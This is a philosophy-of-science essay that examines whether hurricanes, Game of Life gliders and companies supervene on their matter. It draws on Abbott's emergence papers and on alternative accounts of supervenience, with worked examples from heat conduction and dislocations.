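The figure of 1.8 is exact only if the two materials fill equal volumes. Suppose a slab begins and ends with a layer of the poor conductor, so that it has n good layers and n + 1 poor ones. Adding the resistances of the layers gives a conductivity across them of 9(2n + 1)/(10n + 9). This is 1.42 for three layers, 1.73 for 21 and 1.79 for 201. The conductivity approaches 1.8 as n grows, and is within 1 per cent of it from 81 layers onwards.

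This is a simple case of taking a limit, and the rate of convergence shows how large a representative volume has to be. In another example, *What is homogenization?* (2021) treats a flat network of springs as a continuous membrane. The network must measure 64 by 64 before its stiffness comes within 1 per cent of the membrane's. Some materials never get close enough to the limit. *Computational Homogenization of Architectured Materials* (Dirrenberger, Forest and Jeulin, 2019) discusses materials that need new models because engineers design them with internal structure about as large as the finished component.

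Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, has four misgivings about supervenience. The most relevant here concerns limits. He also objects that supervenience leaves open whether higher-level properties are identical to lower-level ones, and that even a finite definition can be useless to science. Finally, he thinks that people who say everything supervenes on the physical facts are often vague about what those facts are. If some forces acted only among many particles at once, the behaviour of large groups would not supervene on facts about particles and the forces between pairs. But physicists would study the new forces and count them as physical, so it would again be true that everything supervenes on "the physical facts".

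Supervenience allows a higher-level property to have infinitely many lower-level realisations. Physicists also use infinity, for example when they let the number of particles grow without bound. Butterfield argues that these uses of infinity are unrelated, so the infinity in supervenience does little or nothing to explain the limits from which physicists derive emergent behaviour.

The layered slabs support Butterfield's view. Infinitely many possible slabs have a conductivity of exactly 1.8, and supervenience puts them all in one group, in no particular order. The slabs with an additional poorly conducting layer form a sequence whose conductivities approach 1.8, but each conductivity is slightly lower than that, so none of these slabs belongs to the group. A complete list of slabs with a conductivity of 1.8 would therefore contain no member of the sequence that explains why 1.8 is a good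 approximation for real slabs. Butterfield accepts that this criticism has to be supported by analysing examples, and elsewhere he does so for four cases from physics.

Butterfield also uses limits to argue that emergence is compatible with reduction, by which he means deducing one theory from another with the help of suitable definitions. Emergent behaviour is supposed to be novel, while a valid deduction adds no new content. He answers that the behaviour can be novel compared with what happens before the limit is reached. The layered material is a modest example. Each ingredient conducts heat equally well in every direction. In the limit of very thin layers, a few lines of arithmetic show that they behave as a perfectly uniform material that conducts heat nearly three times as well in one direction as in another.

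This example doesn't count as emergence if emergent behaviour is defined as behaviour that nobody can deduce. Butterfield presumably wouldn't mind much, because he doubts that either "emergence" or "reduction" has a single best meaning. He needs his meanings of both words to be close to common usage, and they seem to be.

### Whether intermediate scales rule out reduction

Batterman has often presented his examples as a challenge to reductionists. Franklin distinguishes two views that reductionists might hold. The first is that scientists should always start from the smallest parts and work upwards, and Franklin agrees that the case of steel refutes it. The second is that facts about the smallest parts explain why larger-scale models work, and Franklin thinks Batterman's examples do not refute this view.

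The argument uses a model of dislocations developed by Rudolf Peierls and Frank Nabarro. In this model, the stress needed to move a dislocation is

σ = (2μ/(1 − ν)) exp(−2πd/(b(1 − ν))).

Here μ and ν are elastic constants, d is the distance between the planes of atoms that slide past each other, and b is how far they slip in each step. The ratio d/b matters far more than most other details because it appears in the exponential. If ν is 0.3, for example, lowering d/b from 1 to 0.7 makes the stress about fifteen times as large. Ceramics have a low ratio, so their dislocations hardly move and the material cracks, whereas metals have a high ratio and tend to bend.

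Franklin concludes that the atomic lattice explains why dislocations are good variables, since they behave in much the same way across many changes in the underlying detail. The explanation is partial because, as Franklin acknowledges, the elastic constants may come from experiments or from models at other scales. But it undermines the claim that intermediate structures cannot be explained in terms of smaller scales.

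Batterman mainly asks how systems that differ at a small scale can behave the same way at a large one, which is the question about multiple realisability that Fodor could not answer. Franklin and Robertson (2022), in a review of *A Middle Way*, agree that joining the different realisations with "or" leaves the shared behaviour looking like a coincidence. They hold that methods such as homogenisation can explain it, and suggest that small-scale physics can in turn explain why those methods apply. This seems right for the layered material. Two pairs of substances with quite different atoms will give the same overall conductivities of 5 and 1.8 if each pair has individual conductivities of 1 and 9, because the atoms affect the result only through those two numbers.

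Bursten calls the argument about reduction tiresome because it is so often about what people mean by "reduction" and "explanation". In *Against Rigour*, Franklin (2026) argues that the pursuit of rigour in recent debates over reduction has distracted philosophers of physics from the questions that drew them to the subject. For Abbott's purposes, the two sides differ less than they seem to, because Batterman and Franklin both rely on an account of which details make no difference and why, and neither derives that account from supervenience.

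### Rueger's robust supervenience

*Robust Supervenience and Emergence* (Rueger, 2000) builds this insensitivity to detail into supervenience itself by adding a requirement of robustness. Ordinary supervenience compares only things that match exactly in the base. No two steel rails match atom for atom, so an engineer cannot use the fact that their strength supervenes on their atoms to infer anything about one rail from another. If the dependence is also stable under small changes, rails that differ slightly should still behave in much the same way.

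Rueger takes the idea from structural stability in the mathematics of dynamical systems. A system is structurally stable if a slight change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour the same. In a companion paper, Rueger (2000), in *Physical Emergence, Diachronic and Synchronic*, uses this to explain novelty. His main example is the van der Pol oscillator, which obeys

x″ − η(1 − x²)x′ + x = 0.

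Here x is the displacement, x′ is its rate of change and x″ is the rate of change of x′. The term with η adds energy when x is small and removes it when x is large. If η is zero, the oscillator keeps swinging at its initial amplitude. But if η is even slightly above zero, it settles into one cycle from any starting point except complete rest. Early users of the equation applied it to the heartbeat.

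Raising η from 0 to 0.01 therefore changes the whole pattern, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.51 changes only details such as the length of the cycle. Rueger counts the settled cycle as novel relative to the oscillator with η at zero, and the slightly different length as a resultant, in Morgan's sense. Both supervene on the oscillator's equation and parameters, so ordinary supervenience does not distinguish them.

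Requiring stability is an improvement, and it also rules out many useless properties. In a row of a thousand bits with 700 on, flipping any one bit leaves most of the bits on but reverses the parity. The requirement can't apply everywhere, though. A series of single flips can turn any row into any other, so a property that no flip changed would be the same for every row. Rueger can accept this, because he expects stability to fail at certain critical values and locates the novelty at those values. Parity is a more awkward case, because its usefulness depends on changing with every flip.

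A greater difficulty is that somebody has to decide which changes are small. Suppose the layered slab acquires one perfectly insulating film, parallel to the layers, that takes up a thousandth of its thickness. The conductivity along the layers falls from 5 to 4.995, but the conductivity across them falls from 1.8 to zero. The change is tiny by volume, but it blocks every path across the slab. Knowing that this matters for one conductivity and hardly at all for the other requires the same knowledge of geometry that ordinary supervenience did not provide. *Topological supervenience* (Robson, 2016) also adds mathematical structure, in the form of a topology that the properties induce on the set of objects. A topology can express which objects count as close together, but physics is still needed to determine whether that closeness matters for heat or for strength.

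Structural stability may also be too strict a requirement for complicated systems. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Rough system*, stable systems are typical in continuous time with only one or two dimensions, as with Rueger's oscillator. They need not be typical in higher dimensions, and a model of the atmosphere has many dimensions. The encyclopedia also describes a weaker notion, in which only some chosen property has to survive small changes. This would suit a forecaster better, but the forecaster would have to choose the property first.

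Rueger's repair works best when the base stays the same apart from a slight change in some parameter. His oscillator has the same two variables, position and momentum, before and after η changes. A hurricane, however, can remain much the same storm while replacing nearly all its air and moving a thousand kilometres, which is a large change by any ordinary measure of distance between arrangements of molecules.

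## The argument from hurricanes and gliders

Abbott's case against supervenience rests on this turnover of matter. He makes it mostly through examples, but one can set it out in six steps:

1. An entity at energy equilibrium, such as an atom, keeps a fixed set of components, and its state supervenes on them.
2. Most autonomous entities, such as hurricanes and organisms, stay in existence while matter passes through them.
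3. An entity of this sort can leave any limited collection of matter behind and still go on changing its state.
4. If its state can differ while a collection of matter stays the same, its state does not supervene on that collection.
5. The only matter on which its state supervenes is therefore all the matter it may ever meet.
6. Knowing that something supervenes on so large a collection hardly helps anyone to understand it.

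Abbott concludes that supervenience is not very useful for thinking about autonomous entities. He supports step 2 mainly with the hurricane and step 3 with the glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of a computer simulation. Step 4 is just the definition of supervenience.

### Entities that keep their parts

Abbott holds that an entity either has no parts, like an electron, or is a region that stays more orderly than its surroundings. Some of these regions last without a supply of energy. In a hydrogen atom, the electron and the nucleus have less energy together than they would have apart, so they stay together unless something supplies the difference, about 13.6 electronvolts. Physicists call such an arrangement an energy well, and Abbott describes entities of this kind as being at an energy equilibrium. They include molecules and, since gravity also creates energy wells, solar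 systems.

The missing energy also appears as missing mass. A helium nucleus has about 0.75 per cent less mass than two free protons and two free neutrons, and it takes about 28 million electronvolts to pull it apart. Abbott suggests that this energy measures how much of an entity something is. If so, a helium nucleus is two million times as much of an entity as a hydrogen atom, though the word "entity" may be too vague for such a precise comparison.

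Supervenience is straightforward for these things. A hydrogen atom can change its state, for example when it absorbs light and moves to a higher energy level, but this is already a change in the relation between its electron and its nucleus. The base consists of the same two particles today and tomorrow. (The fixed set is partly an idealisation, since the molecules in liquid water constantly swap hydrogen nuclei.)

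Autonomous entities need a continuing supply of energy. In *Reductionism, emergence, and levels of abstractions*, Abbott (2007) renames them "dynamic" entities and calls the other kind "static". His dynamic entities include hurricanes, organisms and social organisations. He adds that a dynamic entity has more mass than its separate components. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a component, since an animal consists largely of molecules, which are static entities with less mass than their separate atoms. The argument about supervenience does not depend on this claim about mass.

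An entity can use energy without exchanging matter. Abbott counts most energy-consuming machines as autonomous, but a digital watch can run for years with only its battery replaced. He explains that energy flows through such a machine's frame, which would last just as well without it, whereas natural autonomous entities use some of their energy to keep themselves in existence. Energy also flows through convecting liquid in a heated dish, but the liquid stays in the dish. Abbott calls this a dissipative structure but not an entity, because the dish supplies the boundary and the pattern need not maintain itself. He therefore claims only that autonomous entities *tend* not to supervene on a fixed set of components, and the claim that they exchange matter needs separate support.

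### The hurricane as a heat engine

A hurricane gets its energy from a warm sea. Wind blowing towards the centre of the storm picks up water vapour, and evaporating each kilogram of water takes about 2.5 million joules of heat. The vapour releases this heat when it rises and condenses in the ring of tall clouds around the eye. If 10 grams of vapour condense out of a kilogram of air, the air is about 25°C warmer than it would be without the condensation.

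Warm air is less dense than cool air at the same pressure, so the column of air over the centre weighs less than the air around it and the pressure at the sea surface falls. The low pressure draws in more air, which moves in a spiral because the Earth is rotating. Faster wind evaporates more water, which brings in more heat. High up, the air flows outwards and eventually loses heat by radiating it into space.

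A heat engine turns part of the heat flowing from a hot place to a cold one into motion. In a hurricane, the hot place is the sea surface, at about 300 kelvin, and the cold place is the top of the storm, at about 200 kelvin. Thermodynamics limits the share of the heat that can become motion to (300 − 200)/300, or one third. Friction with the sea constantly slows the wind, so the storm weakens when it crosses land or cold water and loses its supply of heat.

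Abbott puts the hurricane's heat source in the upper atmosphere, where condensation takes the place of combustion in an ordinary engine. The sea may be a better choice of source, because condensation only releases heat that evaporation has already taken from the water. Either way, most of the energy arrives in water vapour, so the storm cannot get enough new energy without new matter. A hurricane that kept its original air and water and exchanged nothing with its surroundings would soon die out.

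The exchange is also fast. Air moving inwards at 5 metres a second from 400 kilometres away reaches the centre in less than a day, while forecasters may follow a storm for a week or more. Abbott notes that the boundary of a hurricane is somewhat vague, but air and water keep crossing it wherever one draws it.

### Theseus's ship

If all of a hurricane's original air has gone, one might ask in what sense it is still the same hurricane. The usual philosophical example of this problem is the ship of Theseus, which the Athenians repaired until none of its original timber remained. Philosophers disagree about whether it was still the same ship.

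Abbott distinguishes two meanings of "the ship". One is the material ship at a given moment, an equilibrium entity held together by many shallow energy wells, so ordinary weather can damage it. The other is the ship together with the process of maintaining it. This is an autonomous entity, and a social one, since timber and workers pass through it and it perpetuates itself with energy from the surrounding society. Abbott answers that the ship with its maintenance remains the same entity from year to year, but the material ship does not.

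This answer is sensible, and it shows that the argument assumes Monday's hurricane and Friday's are the same thing. The material ship keeps its components partly because Abbott counts it as a different ship once they change. If he treated the hurricane the same way, there would be a new storm at every moment, each with a fixed set of molecules. He does not, because in his view a region that perpetuates itself remains one entity.

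In *Abstractions and implementations*, Abbott later gave a different account of the ship, based on software development. He uses "abstraction" to mean an idea that someone has specified fairly rigorously, and "implementation" to mean something concrete that fits it. The Athenians wanted to honour Theseus with a ship of the right shape and appearance, and they did not mind which pieces of wood it contained. Abbott concludes that the abstraction stayed the same while the implementation changed.

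In another version of the paradox, somebody collects the discarded planks and builds a second ship from them. Abbott says he does not know what would have happened in Athens, but a programmer would treat the ship of Theseus as a "singleton", a type that allows only one instance, so the program would report an error when the second ship appeared.

In the earlier account, the thing that persists is a physical process that has to keep obtaining timber and labour, whereas in the later one it is a specification, which needs neither. The earlier account suits hurricanes better, because what matters about a hurricane is that it has to keep itself going. The later account still applies to them, since Abbott allows that nature can realise an abstraction without anybody intending it. It also makes composition less important. In *The reductionist blind spot*, Abbott (2009) holds that the key relationship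 between levels is implementation, not composition. On that view, it is hardly surprising if a list of a hurricane's components fails to explain the hurricane.

### The glider

Abbott finds it easiest to show what the exchange of matter does to supervenience in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented and Martin Gardner made famous in *Scientific American* in 1970. It has an endless grid of square cells, each of which is either live (on) or dead (off). Every cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. Time passes in steps called generations, and all the cells change together according to two rules:

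- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

All other cells are dead in the next generation.

Suppose the live cells at generation 0 are (1,0), (2,1), (0,2), (1,2) and (2,2), where the first number counts cells to the right and the second counts cells down. The cell (0,1) is dead but has three live neighbours, (1,0), (0,2) and (1,2), so it becomes live. The cell (1,0) has only one live neighbour, (2,1), so it dies. Working through the rest of the grid in the same way gives the generations in the table. The glider's four configurations, or phases, are labelled A to D. The last column counts the live cells in the 36-cell window where both coordinates run from 0 to 5.

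| Generation | Phase | Live cells | Live cells in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | (1,0) (2,1) (0,2) (1,2) (2,2) | 5 |
| 1 | B | (0,1) (2,1) (1,2) (2,2) (1,3) | 5 |
| 2 | C | (2,1) (0,2) (2,2) (1,3) (2,3) | 5 |
| 3 | D | (1,1) (2,2) (3,2) (1,3) (2,3) | 5 |
| 4 | A | (2,1) (3,2) (1,3) (2,3) (3,3) | 5 |
| 19 | D | (5,5) (6,6) (7,6) (5,7) (6,7) | 1 |
| 20 | A | (6,5) (7,6) (5,7) (6,7) (7,7) | 0 |
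| 21 | B | (5,6) (7,6) (6,7) (7,7) (6,8) | 0 |
| 22 | C | (7,6) (5,7) (7,7) (6,8) (7,8) | 0 |
| 23 | D | (6,6) (7,7) (8,7) (6,8) (7,8) | 0 |

At generation 4 the glider has its original shape again, one cell further right and one further down. Only one cell, (2,1), is live at both generation 0 and generation 4, and from generation 8 onwards none of the original five cells is live. Abbott defines a glider as a sequence of connected groups of live cells, in which the rules produce each group from the previous one. He can still speak of one glider because this definition doesn't require any particular cell to belong to it.

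The glider's phase does not supervene on the 36 cells in the window, because it is not a function of their states. From generation 20 onwards every cell in the window is dead, but the glider continues through its four phases outside. It is in phase A at generation 20 and phase B at generation 21, although the window is the same in both generations.

The same is true of any other finite set of cells. Let N be a positive whole number at least as large as every coordinate in the set. After 4k generations the glider has moved k cells right and k cells down, and from then on each of its live cells has at least one coordinate of k + 1 or more. So all the cells in the set are dead from generation 4N onwards, while the phase keeps changing. For the window, N is 5, so its cells are all dead from generation 20 onwards.

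Abbott also considers a fuller description of the glider's state that includes its position on the grid. The empty window already shows that this fuller state does not supervene on the window either, and counting shows it too. A set of n cells has at most 2ⁿ states, so it can distinguish at most 2ⁿ positions, but an undisturbed glider on an endless grid passes through an unlimited number of them. The window's 36 cells have 2³⁶ states, or nearly 69 billion, though this glider produces only 20 of them. Counting alone could not show that the phase fails to supervene on the window, because the glider has only four phases and even two cells have four states.

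Patterns that stay in one place behave like Abbott's atoms. In a block of four live cells arranged in a square, each live cell has three live neighbours and each dead cell nearby has at most two, so nothing changes. Whether the block is there depends only on a fixed set of cells, the block and the dead cells around it. An undisturbed block has only one state, which makes its supervenience rather trivial. Three live cells in a row are a better example, because they switch between a horizontal row and a vertical one at every generation, and the state of one end cell is enough to tell which it is. A pattern can therefore keep changing while its state supervenes on a small fixed base, but the glider is more difficult because it moves away.

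Some infinite sets of cells do provide a base. One is the whole of what Abbott calls the "glide path", the strip of cells that the glider crosses, which here is four diagonals wide. He notes, correctly, that a suitable infinite part of the path may be enough. Two of the diagonals, the cells (x, y) with x = y + 1 and those with x = y − 1, are enough, though they still contain infinitely many cells. In phase A, two cells are live on the first diagonal and one on the second, and in phase B it is the other way round. Phases C and D have one live cell on each diagonal, but in phase C they are in the same column and in phase D they are not. These differences identify the phase, and the locations of the live cells give the glider's position.

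The proof needs an infinite grid, which Abbott assumes. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells whose opposite edges join, the glider would return to its starting point after 400 generations and its path would contain only 400 cells, so a finite base would be enough. But the window of 36 cells would still fail, because it would be empty most of the time. As with the rows of bits, the problem is more dramatic in the infinite case but also arises in the finite one.

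### From gliders to organisms and firms

To get from the glider to the hurricane, Abbott suggests imagining that the glider stays still while the grid moves underneath it. The glider then changes shape in place as cells enter at the front and leave at the back. Food, water and air pass through organisms in much the same way. People are born into families and die, and employees join and leave companies. Abbott thinks the same reasoning applies to all of them.

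A glider does not use energy as a hurricane does, so it is an analogy only for the exchange of matter. Abbott did not claim that gliders were entities, and he observed that in the Game of Life they run for free. He later described symbolic entities inside computers as a third class, "subsidized" entities. These persist because symbols do not wear out, and the energy that keeps the computer running is not counted as energy they use.

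The analogy also needs a small correction. A window becomes blank after the glider has left it, but air that has left a hurricane keeps moving, so we cannot point to two times at which the old air is in exactly the same state. We can instead compare two possible Fridays. Suppose that on both, all of Monday's air has left the storm, and every molecule of that air has the same position and motion. The storm's wind could still be stronger on one Friday than on the other, because the storm now consists of different air. The storm's strength therefore does not supervene on Monday's air.

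A company works in the same way. Once all its founders have retired, it can open a new branch or go bankrupt without any change in the founders, so its current state does not supervene on facts about them.

Counting companies as autonomous entities requires a broad idea of energy, and Abbott treats both money and food as "frozen" energy. Brodu, in *A Synthesis and a Practical Approach to Complex Systems*, restates Abbott's definition and suggests that in social settings energy may stand for skills, money or time. Brodu also warns that this makes the definition circular, because energy then means whatever the entities in a system can use. This criticism of the definition is fair, but it weakens the argument about supervenience less, because that argument depends only on the fact that employees come and go.

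Abbott concludes that autonomous entities supervene only on all the matter with which they may come into contact during their lifetimes, and not on "any collection of matter that gives us any intellectual leverage". This is narrower than the claim that hurricanes do not supervene on matter. He considers only fixed collections, and whether a different sort of base would do better is a separate question.

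The word "may" makes the collection larger than it first appears. An undisturbed glider has only one path, but a hurricane in the Atlantic could turn towards Mexico or Ireland, so the base must include the air and water along every route the storm could take.

Even the matter that an entity actually encounters over its lifetime can far exceed the matter it contains at any one time. An adult breathes roughly 11,000 litres of air a day, or nearly 400 tonnes over 80 years. That is several thousand times the person's weight, not counting food and water. Nobody would study someone's health by listing the molecules in all that air, most of which the person has not breathed yet.

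"All the matter" is probably more than the base needs. Half the glide path was enough for the glider, and most of the nitrogen a person breathes in is exhaled without doing anything. But a smaller base would still have to contain matter from every period of the entity's life, and choosing it would require knowing how the entity works. The same difficulty arose with the layered materials.

Abbott also uses the conclusion to help explain why the higher-level sciences seem "softer" than physics and chemistry. In his view, they study entities that do not correspond to any compact lump of matter, which makes those entities hard to grasp by hand or with an instrument. This may be partly right for families and corporations. It is less convincing as a general explanation, because hurricanes have no fixed matter either, and the physics of hurricanes does not seem especially soft.

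### The version for *Complexity*

The passage on hurricanes and gliders comes from a long version of *Emergence Explained* and seems to have been removed before the paper appeared in the journal *Complexity* in 2006. Abbott cites the journal article together with a preprint whose file name adds the word "Abstractions". In a draft with that title, he keeps the row of five bits and his conclusion about supervenience, but leaves the discussion of entities to a second part. The draft mentions hurricanes only briefly. It uses gliders to illustrate emergence but doesn't discuss what they supervene on. It also omits his statement that autonomous entities are a reason emergence has been so difficult to define.

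Abbott probably made the change because he divided the paper in two, not because he changed his mind. In the outline at the start of the draft, he still promises a section on entities that will show why supervenience is less powerful than one might have hoped, but the draft contains no such section.

In the long version, Abbott suggested that infinite domains might cause the difficulty, but in the draft he attributes it to the use of supervenience in "a dynamic universe". His new example is an endless row of bits that can change at every tick of a clock, with the statement "At time n the nth bit is on". At time 1 the statement is about bit 1, at time 2 it is about bit 2, and so on. If the base leaves out bit 1,000, it does not determine whether the statement is true at time 1,000, so the base must include every bit. Abbott compares this to saying that a statement about a person supervenes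 on statements about all the atoms in the universe, which may be true but does not help to reduce one to the other.

The new example works like a one-bit glider that moves one place at every tick. The statement depends on a single bit at each moment, but over time it depends on all of them. This is closer to the problem with hurricanes than the earlier statement about prime-numbered bits, which depended on the whole row at once.

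But the example is flawed, because the statement supervenes on the bits only if the base also includes the time. Suppose that bit 1 is always on, bit 2 is always off and none of the other bits ever changes. The statement is then true at time 1 and false at time 2, although every bit is the same. Abbott assumes that some mechanism can supply the time. The glider needs no clock, because the live cells on its path already determine its position and phase.

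## Whether a different base rescues supervenience

The forged El Greco contains none of the original's paint, but it must show the same arrangement of colours because its molecules have the same properties and arrangement as the original's. Supervenience, as philosophers define it, relates properties, and two things can have the same properties without sharing any matter. Abbott's argument is about particular cells and air, so a different base may avoid it.

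Abbott's definition allows other bases. He requires only that the higher-level and lower-level predicates apply to some common subject matter, and he explains in a footnote that when he writes of phenomena supervening on phenomena, he means statements about them or their properties. The restriction to named cells comes from his examples, which use base statements such as "bit 3 is on".

### What the standard definitions compare

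Individual supervenience compares single things. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and for the Game of Life it can be an entire run of the game. The weak version holds if, within any one possible world, no two things that have the same base properties differ in their higher-level properties. The strong version extends the comparison to things in different worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy omits times from these definitions, but a glider keeps changing, so the things to compare are gliders at particular generations.

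If the base is the arrangement of a glider's own live cells and the higher-level property is its phase, both versions hold, because being in phase A is just having a certain arrangement, on this grid or any other. Similarly, a hurricane's wind speed is an average of the motions of the air, so two storms whose air has the same arrangement and motion have the same winds, even if they share no molecules.

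Weak and strong supervenience differ when a property depends on the rules. If two gliders on one grid have the same arrangement and the same surroundings for several cells in every direction, either both will be one cell further along after four generations or neither will. But in a world where dead cells never come to life, the same five cells could not travel. Whether they will travel therefore supervenes weakly on their arrangement and surroundings, and strongly only if we compare only worlds with the same rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone who accepts a weak claim and denies the strong one has to explain why, within each world, things with the same base properties also have the same supervening properties. Here the explanation is easy, since every cell of a grid obeys the same rules.

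In 1982 Terence Horgan proposed comparing regions of space-time instead of objects. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix*, regional supervenience holds if any two regions alike in every intrinsic lower-level respect are also alike in every intrinsic higher-level respect. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of what lies outside it. Like individual supervenience, regional supervenience has a weak version, which compares regions within one world, and a strong version, which also compares regions in different worlds. On the Life grid, a region can be a five-by-five square of cells at one generation. If two such squares match cell for cell and one contains a glider in phase A, so does the other. Two blocks of atmosphere that match molecule for molecule likewise contain equally strong storms.

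Global supervenience holds if any two worlds with the same overall pattern of base properties also have the same overall pattern of higher-level properties. For instance, two runs of the Game of Life with the same live cells at every generation have the same gliders.

To decide whether two worlds have the same pattern, we pair up the things in them, but a pairing that preserves one pattern may not preserve another. Leuenberger (2009), in *What Is Global Supervenience?*, imagines one world containing a red cube and a blue sphere, and another containing a blue cube and a red sphere. Pairing red with red preserves colour, and pairing cube with cube preserves shape, but no pairing preserves both. Strong global supervenience, the version described earlier, requires every pairing that preserves the base to preserve the higher level too. Weak global supervenience requires only that if some pairing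 preserves the base, some pairing, perhaps a different one, preserves the higher level.

### The whole grid or the whole atmosphere

The simplest repair is to make the base so large that the entity cannot leave it. The whole grid consists of the same cells at generations 0 and 20, and at every generation their states determine the glider's phase and position. Similarly, the state of the whole atmosphere at a given moment determines how hard a hurricane's wind is blowing.

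Abbott would accept this, because the whole grid includes the glider's path, but he would reply that so large a base does not help. The definitions support him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* points out that if two worlds differ by a single misplaced atom, global supervenience allows them to differ in any way at the higher level. Suppose two atmospheres match except for one molecule over the Pacific. Their bases differ, so global supervenience allows one to have a hurricane in the Atlantic while the other has clear skies.

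A version of supervenience based on similarity would deal with the molecule example. It requires that things without large differences in the base also have no large differences at the higher level. But a heat wave over the Pacific is a large difference in the atmosphere, so even this version puts no limit on how much the Atlantic may differ. It lacks information about which parts of the atmosphere matter to which storm.

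Comparing past states of the atmosphere would not show whether something supervenes on it. The atmosphere presumably never returns to exactly the same state, so the price of tea has never changed without some change in the atmosphere, and the same is true of the strength of hurricanes. Leuenberger holds that any account of global supervenience should respect the principle that, in the extreme case where no two possible worlds shared a pattern of base properties, everything would supervene on those properties. The price of tea does not supervene on the atmosphere, since the price could have been different with the atmosphere in the same state. But people know this because they know something about air and prices, and they could not have learned it from any record of the atmosphere.

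The wide base can still yield a local conclusion if one adds a further principle. In 1992 Cranston Paull and Theodore Sider proposed that for any object in any world, there is another world that contains an exact duplicate of it and nothing else, apart from its parts and whatever its existence entails. A similar step is easy in the Game of Life, because any arrangement of live cells is allowed. If two gliders on crowded grids had the same arrangement but different phases, copying each onto an otherwise empty grid would produce two grids with the same pattern of live and dead cells. The copies would still differ in phase, because phase is intrinsic, and this would contradict global supervenience. So any two gliders with the same arrangement are in the same phase, whatever else is on their grids.

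A copy of a hurricane alone in empty space would fly apart at once, but at the first instant its winds would be as strong as the original's, so the argument also works for wind speed. But it works only because wind speed and phase are intrinsic, and we have to know that before we can use it. Knowing that a property is intrinsic already means knowing that distant cells or air can be ignored.

### A base that moves

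The conclusion of that argument suggests a better base, whatever cells the glider occupies at the time. The window of 36 cells is empty at both generations 20 and 21, although the glider goes from phase A to phase B. The arrangement of the glider's own cells also changes, so the difference in phase now comes with a difference in the base. Davidson wrote, in the second half of his statement of supervenience, that no object can change mentally without also changing physically in some way. Similarly, a glider cannot change its phase without changing its arrangement, even if nothing changes in the window it has left.

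The counterexample therefore fails, and so does Abbott's conclusion that such an entity supervenes on no useful set of cells or matter smaller than everything it may ever meet. That conclusion follows only if the base must keep the same members. If its members can change, nine cells are enough at any moment, because each phase of the glider fits inside a three-by-three square. A fixed base would have to contain infinitely many cells.

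Kim had published a definition in 1988, called multiple-domain supervenience, that makes the moving base exact. The higher-level properties belong to one group of things, the base properties belong to another, and a relation links the two groups. The groups could be gliders and cells, with each glider linked to the cells it currently occupies. If the cells linked to one glider match those linked to another, the two gliders must be in the same phase. As a glider travels, the relation links it to new cells, but the definition stays the same.

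The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends this version for people who regard a society as a separate object from its members. It also suits Abbott's corporations. A company's wage bill supervenes on what it pays its present employees, though not on what it paid its founders, who have all retired, so two companies with different staff on the same salaries have the same wage bill.

The choice of base still takes some care, because "arrangement" can mean several things. Phases A and C are mirror images across the diagonal along which the glider travels, so the distances between the five live cells are the same in both. If the base recorded only those distances, the glider could change from phase A to phase C without any difference in the base. The base therefore also has to record directions, such as which cell is to the right of which.

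### Two things in the same place

The moving base raises a puzzle about what has the higher-level properties. At noon on Monday, a hurricane and the air inside it fill the same region and have the same mass and motion. Yet the air could survive the end of the storm, as molecules scattered over the ocean, and the hurricane can survive the loss of all that air. If they are two things, they differ in what they can survive even though their physical state at noon is the same.

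Philosophers usually discuss this problem using a statue and the clay it consists of. In Allan Gibbard's version, somebody synthesises a lump of clay, Lumpl, already in the form of a statue, Goliath, and later destroys both at once. They have the same shape, weight and history, but only Lumpl could have survived being squashed into a ball. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to The Metaphysics of Mass Expressions* credits Burke with first pressing the objection, in 1992, that such differences seem to have no basis. Its example is a wooden table, where the wood is table-shaped and supports objects just as the table does.

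Ordinary individual supervenience fails if Lumpl and Goliath are distinct, because they match in the base but differ in what they could survive. Kim's multiple-domain version fails too, because it requires that if two lumps of clay match in the base, everything in the same place as one must match everything in the same place as the other in what it could survive. A statue and a lump do not match in that respect.

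Dean Zimmerman proposed a weaker condition in 1995, which philosophers call coincident-friendly supervenience. If two lumps are alike in the base, then for each thing that coincides with one of them, *some* matching thing must coincide with the other. Wherever there is clay exactly like Lumpl, there must be one thing that could survive squashing and another that could not. The strong form applies the condition across worlds and the weak form within each world. A hurricane also satisfies the condition, because an exact duplicate of the region it fills would presumably contain both a body of air and a storm.

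Philosophers dispute whether this removes the puzzle. Sider (1999), in *Global Supervenience and Identity across Times and Worlds*, defended those who accept coincident objects by observing that weak global supervenience can hold even when the strong version fails. Shagrir (2002), in *Global supervenience, coincident entities and anti-individualism*, replied that the weak version is not an adequate notion of dependence, and Karen Bennett made a similar case. She compared the base properties and the higher-level properties to patterns on two plates, one on top of the other. Weak global supervenience would still hold if someone spun the top plate. For two gliders in phases A and B, it would allow a duplicate grid on which the glider arranged like A was in phase B, and vice versa.

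Sider (2008), in *Yet Another Paper on the Supervenience Argument against Coincident Entities*, found these objections compelling and offered a new defence. He compares the statue and the clay to a pair of hands in an otherwise empty universe. The hands are opposite-handed, but there is no fact about which of them is the right hand. Similarly, Lumpl and Goliath may be "opposite-capable" of surviving being squashed, with no fact about which one could survive. Since the relation is symmetrical, it can supervene on their physical properties even in the strong sense.

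The proposal is ingenious but hardly necessary for a hurricane. Gibbard's statue and clay are a difficult case because they exist for exactly the same period. The hurricane and the air that makes it up on Monday separate within days, so they differ in where they go as well as in what might have happened to them. *Statues and Lumps* argues more generally that an object's properties at other times can help to explain what sort of thing it is. A base confined to one moment leaves out those properties.

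### Position and history

Some properties supervene only on a base that includes relations and history, and being a dollar is a simple example. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, the shapes printed on a dollar bill supervene on the arrangement of ink, but being a dollar does not. A perfect counterfeit has the same ink in the same places but isn't a dollar, so the base must also include who printed the bill and where.

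A glider's position is relational in this way. Two gliders can have the same arrangement in different places, so position does not supervene on arrangement. It also does not supervene on the pattern of the whole grid if that pattern consists only of which cells are live and how the cells lie relative to one another. Suppose two endless grids each contain only one glider, and the grids are identical except that the second glider is three places further right. Pair every cell on the first grid with the cell three places to its right on the second. Live cells are then paired with live cells and dead cells with dead cells, and the directions between cells stay the same. The two grids therefore have the same pattern, although the gliders have different coordinates.

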